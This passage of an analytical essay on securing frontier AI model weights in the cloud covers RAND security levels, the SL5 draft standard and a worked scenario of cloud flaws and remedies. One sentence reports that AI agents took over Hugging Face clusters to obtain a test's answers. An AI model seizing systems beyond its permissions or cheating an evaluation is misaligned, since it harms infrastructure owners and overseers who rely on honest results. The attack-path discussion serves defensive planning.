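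| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it requires of a cloud customer |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud machines are acceptable |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, with their encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | No machines shared with other organizations, a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, and two independent layers of security |
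| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate systems, a hardware limit on outgoing data, confidential computing and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers |

A separate account on shared machines can be part of a system that meets SL1 or SL2, but not SL3. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet SL4's requirement for physical separation, though a more specialized service might. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

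The levels are expert judgements, not measurements. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3's measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

One might object that capable attackers would not bother with a cross-tenant flaw. Attackers usually do have easier ways into a cloud account, and a spy agency could bribe an employee instead. It might also hesitate to use a valuable flaw that the provider could fix for everyone within days of noticing it.

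But as a laboratory gets better at protecting its staff and passwords, its cloud provider becomes a relatively easier target. Storm-0558 read the State Department's email without breaking into the department's own network. RAND adds that agencies collect unknown flaws and reuse them, so each further use takes little extra effort. It cites its own earlier study, in which a typical flaw stayed secret for five years after an exploit developer found it. That figure is for software in general. Cloud providers can change their code more often, which may shorten the life of a flaw, although NotLegit was open on Azure for more than four years.

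Weaker attackers may also be catching up. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over several clusters at Hugging Face to get the answers to a test.

### What later security standards require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state.

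The draft would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, in "enclaves" that each occupy a single building and run only tested and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent anyone from copying the weights out even if every other protection fails. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices, which could rule out training one model across several sites. The Task Force wants laboratories, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

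These rules suit a model that a laboratory uses for its own research better than one it sells over the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. They would use one-way data links and formally verified protocols, which would limit connectivity and make the software hard to change. An ordinary cloud account would meet neither design.

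The laboratories' own commitments are less clear. RAND noted in 2024 that several had published policies linking a model's capabilities to the safety measures it requires, but that these policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. The SL5 draft lists OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer among its contributors, but states that this does not imply endorsement. It does not commit any laboratory to meeting the standard.

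### Why a stolen model differs from a leaked key

After ChaosDB, customers could disable their old keys by replacing them, but no comparable step would disable a stolen copy of a model. To run the copy, the thief needs hardware and a description of the model's structure, though they may be able to work out the structure from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model in 2024 at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

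An attacker may not need a full copy of the weights. RAND warns that compressed weights still work fairly well, and that even a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities. Citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, it counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, but does not trace either to a cloud flaw.

The contrast with keys is only partial, because some keys are very hard to replace. RAND mentions the copy protection on DVDs, which became permanently useless after its decryption key leaked, and Microsoft took eight months to retire the Cosmos Master Key. Models also go out of date, so someone who steals the weights may gain an advantage of only a few months.

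That could still be a serious loss. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to be worth more for automating AI research inside a laboratory than for serving customers. If so, a rival could use a stolen model to build the next one. A model that can help people break into computers also keeps that ability after a better one comes out.

### What the customer can prevent or see

To protect themselves, customers can choose a provider with a good record, encrypt files before uploading them and rent machines that nobody else uses. These measures add to the account boundary, so anyone who recommends them accepts that the boundary is not enough by itself.

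Detection is a better objection, because customers sometimes notice an intrusion before the provider does, as the State Department did with Storm-0558. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights where no employee has reason to go and raising an alarm if anyone opens it, but adds that many experts think such traps don't work.

In a cloud account, an alarm like this would normally depend on the provider's logs. Reading a directory with an actor token left no entry in the victim's logs, and theft using the storage service's own credentials might look like routine traffic. Even a working alarm might come too late, because a thief with a fast connection can copy the weights in minutes.

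### An invented developer with four dependencies

Suppose a developer has a one-terabyte model and sets up its systems like this:

- The weights are in object storage, in a separate account that only five employees can use.
- The provider encrypts the file and holds the keys.
- A managed database stores a record of every job. The provider's scheduling tool writes these records and includes the access key that the job used to fetch the weights.
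- The provider runs the inference cluster, where the developer's containers share machines with other tenants' containers.

All the developer's own settings are correct. Several kinds of flaw would still expose the model.

A flaw in the storage service is the most direct route to the weights. An attacker who can make requests as the service itself needs nothing else to read them, because the provider holds the encryption keys.

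An attacker who exploits a database flaw like CosmosEscape must first read the access key in the job records and then use it to download the weights. The keys that customers stored at SAP AI Core posed the same danger.

Another tenant in the inference cluster can escape from its container and read the weights in the machine's memory, where they are not encrypted. A flaw in the identity service lets an attacker impersonate the developer's administrator and open the bucket. A flaw in the provider's management software can give an attacker control of the machines that run the model. A hardware leak would be far too slow to extract the weights but might reveal the access key.

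### Removing one dependency at a time

The developer now makes four changes. The table shows whether each kind of flaw could still lead to theft of the weights. Each column includes the changes to its left.

| Flaw in | At the start | Whole servers for inference | No access keys in the database | Developer's own encryption keys | Keys only for attested machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
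| Managed database | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Identity service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Container isolation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Provider's management software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Shared processors | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The developer first rents whole physical servers for itself and runs its own cluster on them. This removes other tenants' containers from the servers, but an attacker could still get the whole weights file through the storage service. The provider may also keep access to the servers. On one GPU cloud, Nanos and colleagues found that the provider's key gave root access to every machine in their cluster without a password.

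Next, the developer removes access keys from the database, giving each job a temporary token and keeping only file names in the records. An intruder in the database can then learn where the weights are but cannot fetch them. This assumes that no program acts on instructions in the records. CosmosEscape let an attacker write records as well as read them, so if the scheduler runs whatever job the database lists, an attacker could add one that copies the weights.

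If the developer encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key on its own server outside the cloud, an attacker can't read them directly through the storage service. Someone posing as the administrator might still be able to reinstall a machine with hostile software and use it to request the key.

Finally, the developer uses confidential computing, with a key server that releases the decryption key only to machines that attest they are running approved software. The key server has its own logins, so a forged cloud identity does not open it. The provider's management software is now dangerous mainly if it is part of the approved software.

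After the last change, the weights would probably stay secret even if the account boundary failed completely, so the developer finally has an independent layer in RAND's sense. The developer still has to trust its own staff and software, the chip makers and anyone who can physically reach the servers. It might also have to do without the last change for a large training job.

### How the risk grows with the number of services

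A real developer may depend on many more services than this. Suppose that each of n services has a probability p of having a serious cross-tenant flaw in a given year, and that the services fail independently. The probability that at least one of them has such a flaw is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2% and n is 20, each service has a 98% chance of getting through the year without a flaw. The chance that all 20 do is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one flaw. The 2% is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real rate. The rate probably also differs between services, with a mature storage system likely to be safer than a new notebook feature.

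The services are also unlikely to fail independently, because a provider's services often share an identity system, networks and code, so one defect can affect several of them. However the services are connected, the yearly chance of a flaw in at least one of the 20 must lie between 2% and 40%. It would be 2% if all of them always failed together, though that flaw would expose everything at once, and 40% if no two ever failed in the same year.

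A flaw leads to a theft only if an attacker finds it before a researcher or the provider does, wants this developer's model, and can reach the weights through that service. If attackers find one flaw in ten first, and half of those flaws lead to a theft from this developer, the 33% falls to about 1.7% a year. Like the 2%, these fractions are invented, and they could be much higher for a model that several states want.

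The formula is more useful for comparing remedies. If only 5 services can reach the weights instead of 20, the chance of a flaw in at least one of them falls from 33% to about 10%. Making each of the 20 services a quarter as likely to have a flaw would have almost the same effect, but only the provider can do that, whereas the developer can often reduce the number of services on its own.

### What separate accounts do well

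Separate accounts are still worth having because they protect against much more common problems. RAND cites figures showing that more than 11% of over 20,000 US data breaches were accidental disclosures by organizations, and that nearly half of security incidents in Google Cloud customers' accounts were due to weak passwords. If a thief gets an engineer's password for the main research account, it won't give access to a separate account for the weights unless that engineer can use both.

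Account boundaries can also limit the damage from a mistake. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally published 38 terabytes of internal data, including passwords and keys, through an Azure access token that covered more than its staff intended. The token probably wouldn't have exposed the most sensitive files if they had been in another account.

Laboratories also have secrets besides their weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that the ideas behind a model are scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a laboratory can't secure them as it would a single file. Researchers need much of this material every day, so it will probably stay behind ordinary account boundaries even if the weights move to an isolated network.

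Leaving the cloud could make matters worse. RAND advises small and medium-sized organizations to rely on large, trusted platforms, because security systems they build themselves are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. Even SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of staff if that is more. Physical security is also hard, and RAND mentions a Chicago data centre that intruders broke into four times in two years. A laboratory's own habits may be the weakest point. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, some developers still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

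The largest laboratories may already rely on more than account boundaries. Nanos and colleagues say that frontier laboratories rent whole servers, insist on "zero-trust" policies (which trust no machine or user just because it is on the internal network), and generally allow the cloud operator only read-only access to its own systems. They name no laboratory and give no further evidence, but the claim fits what RAND recommends from SL3 upwards. These measures mainly protect the machines that run a model. Nanos and colleagues do not say where the laboratories store other copies of the weights, which an attacker could still download through a flaw in the storage or identity service.
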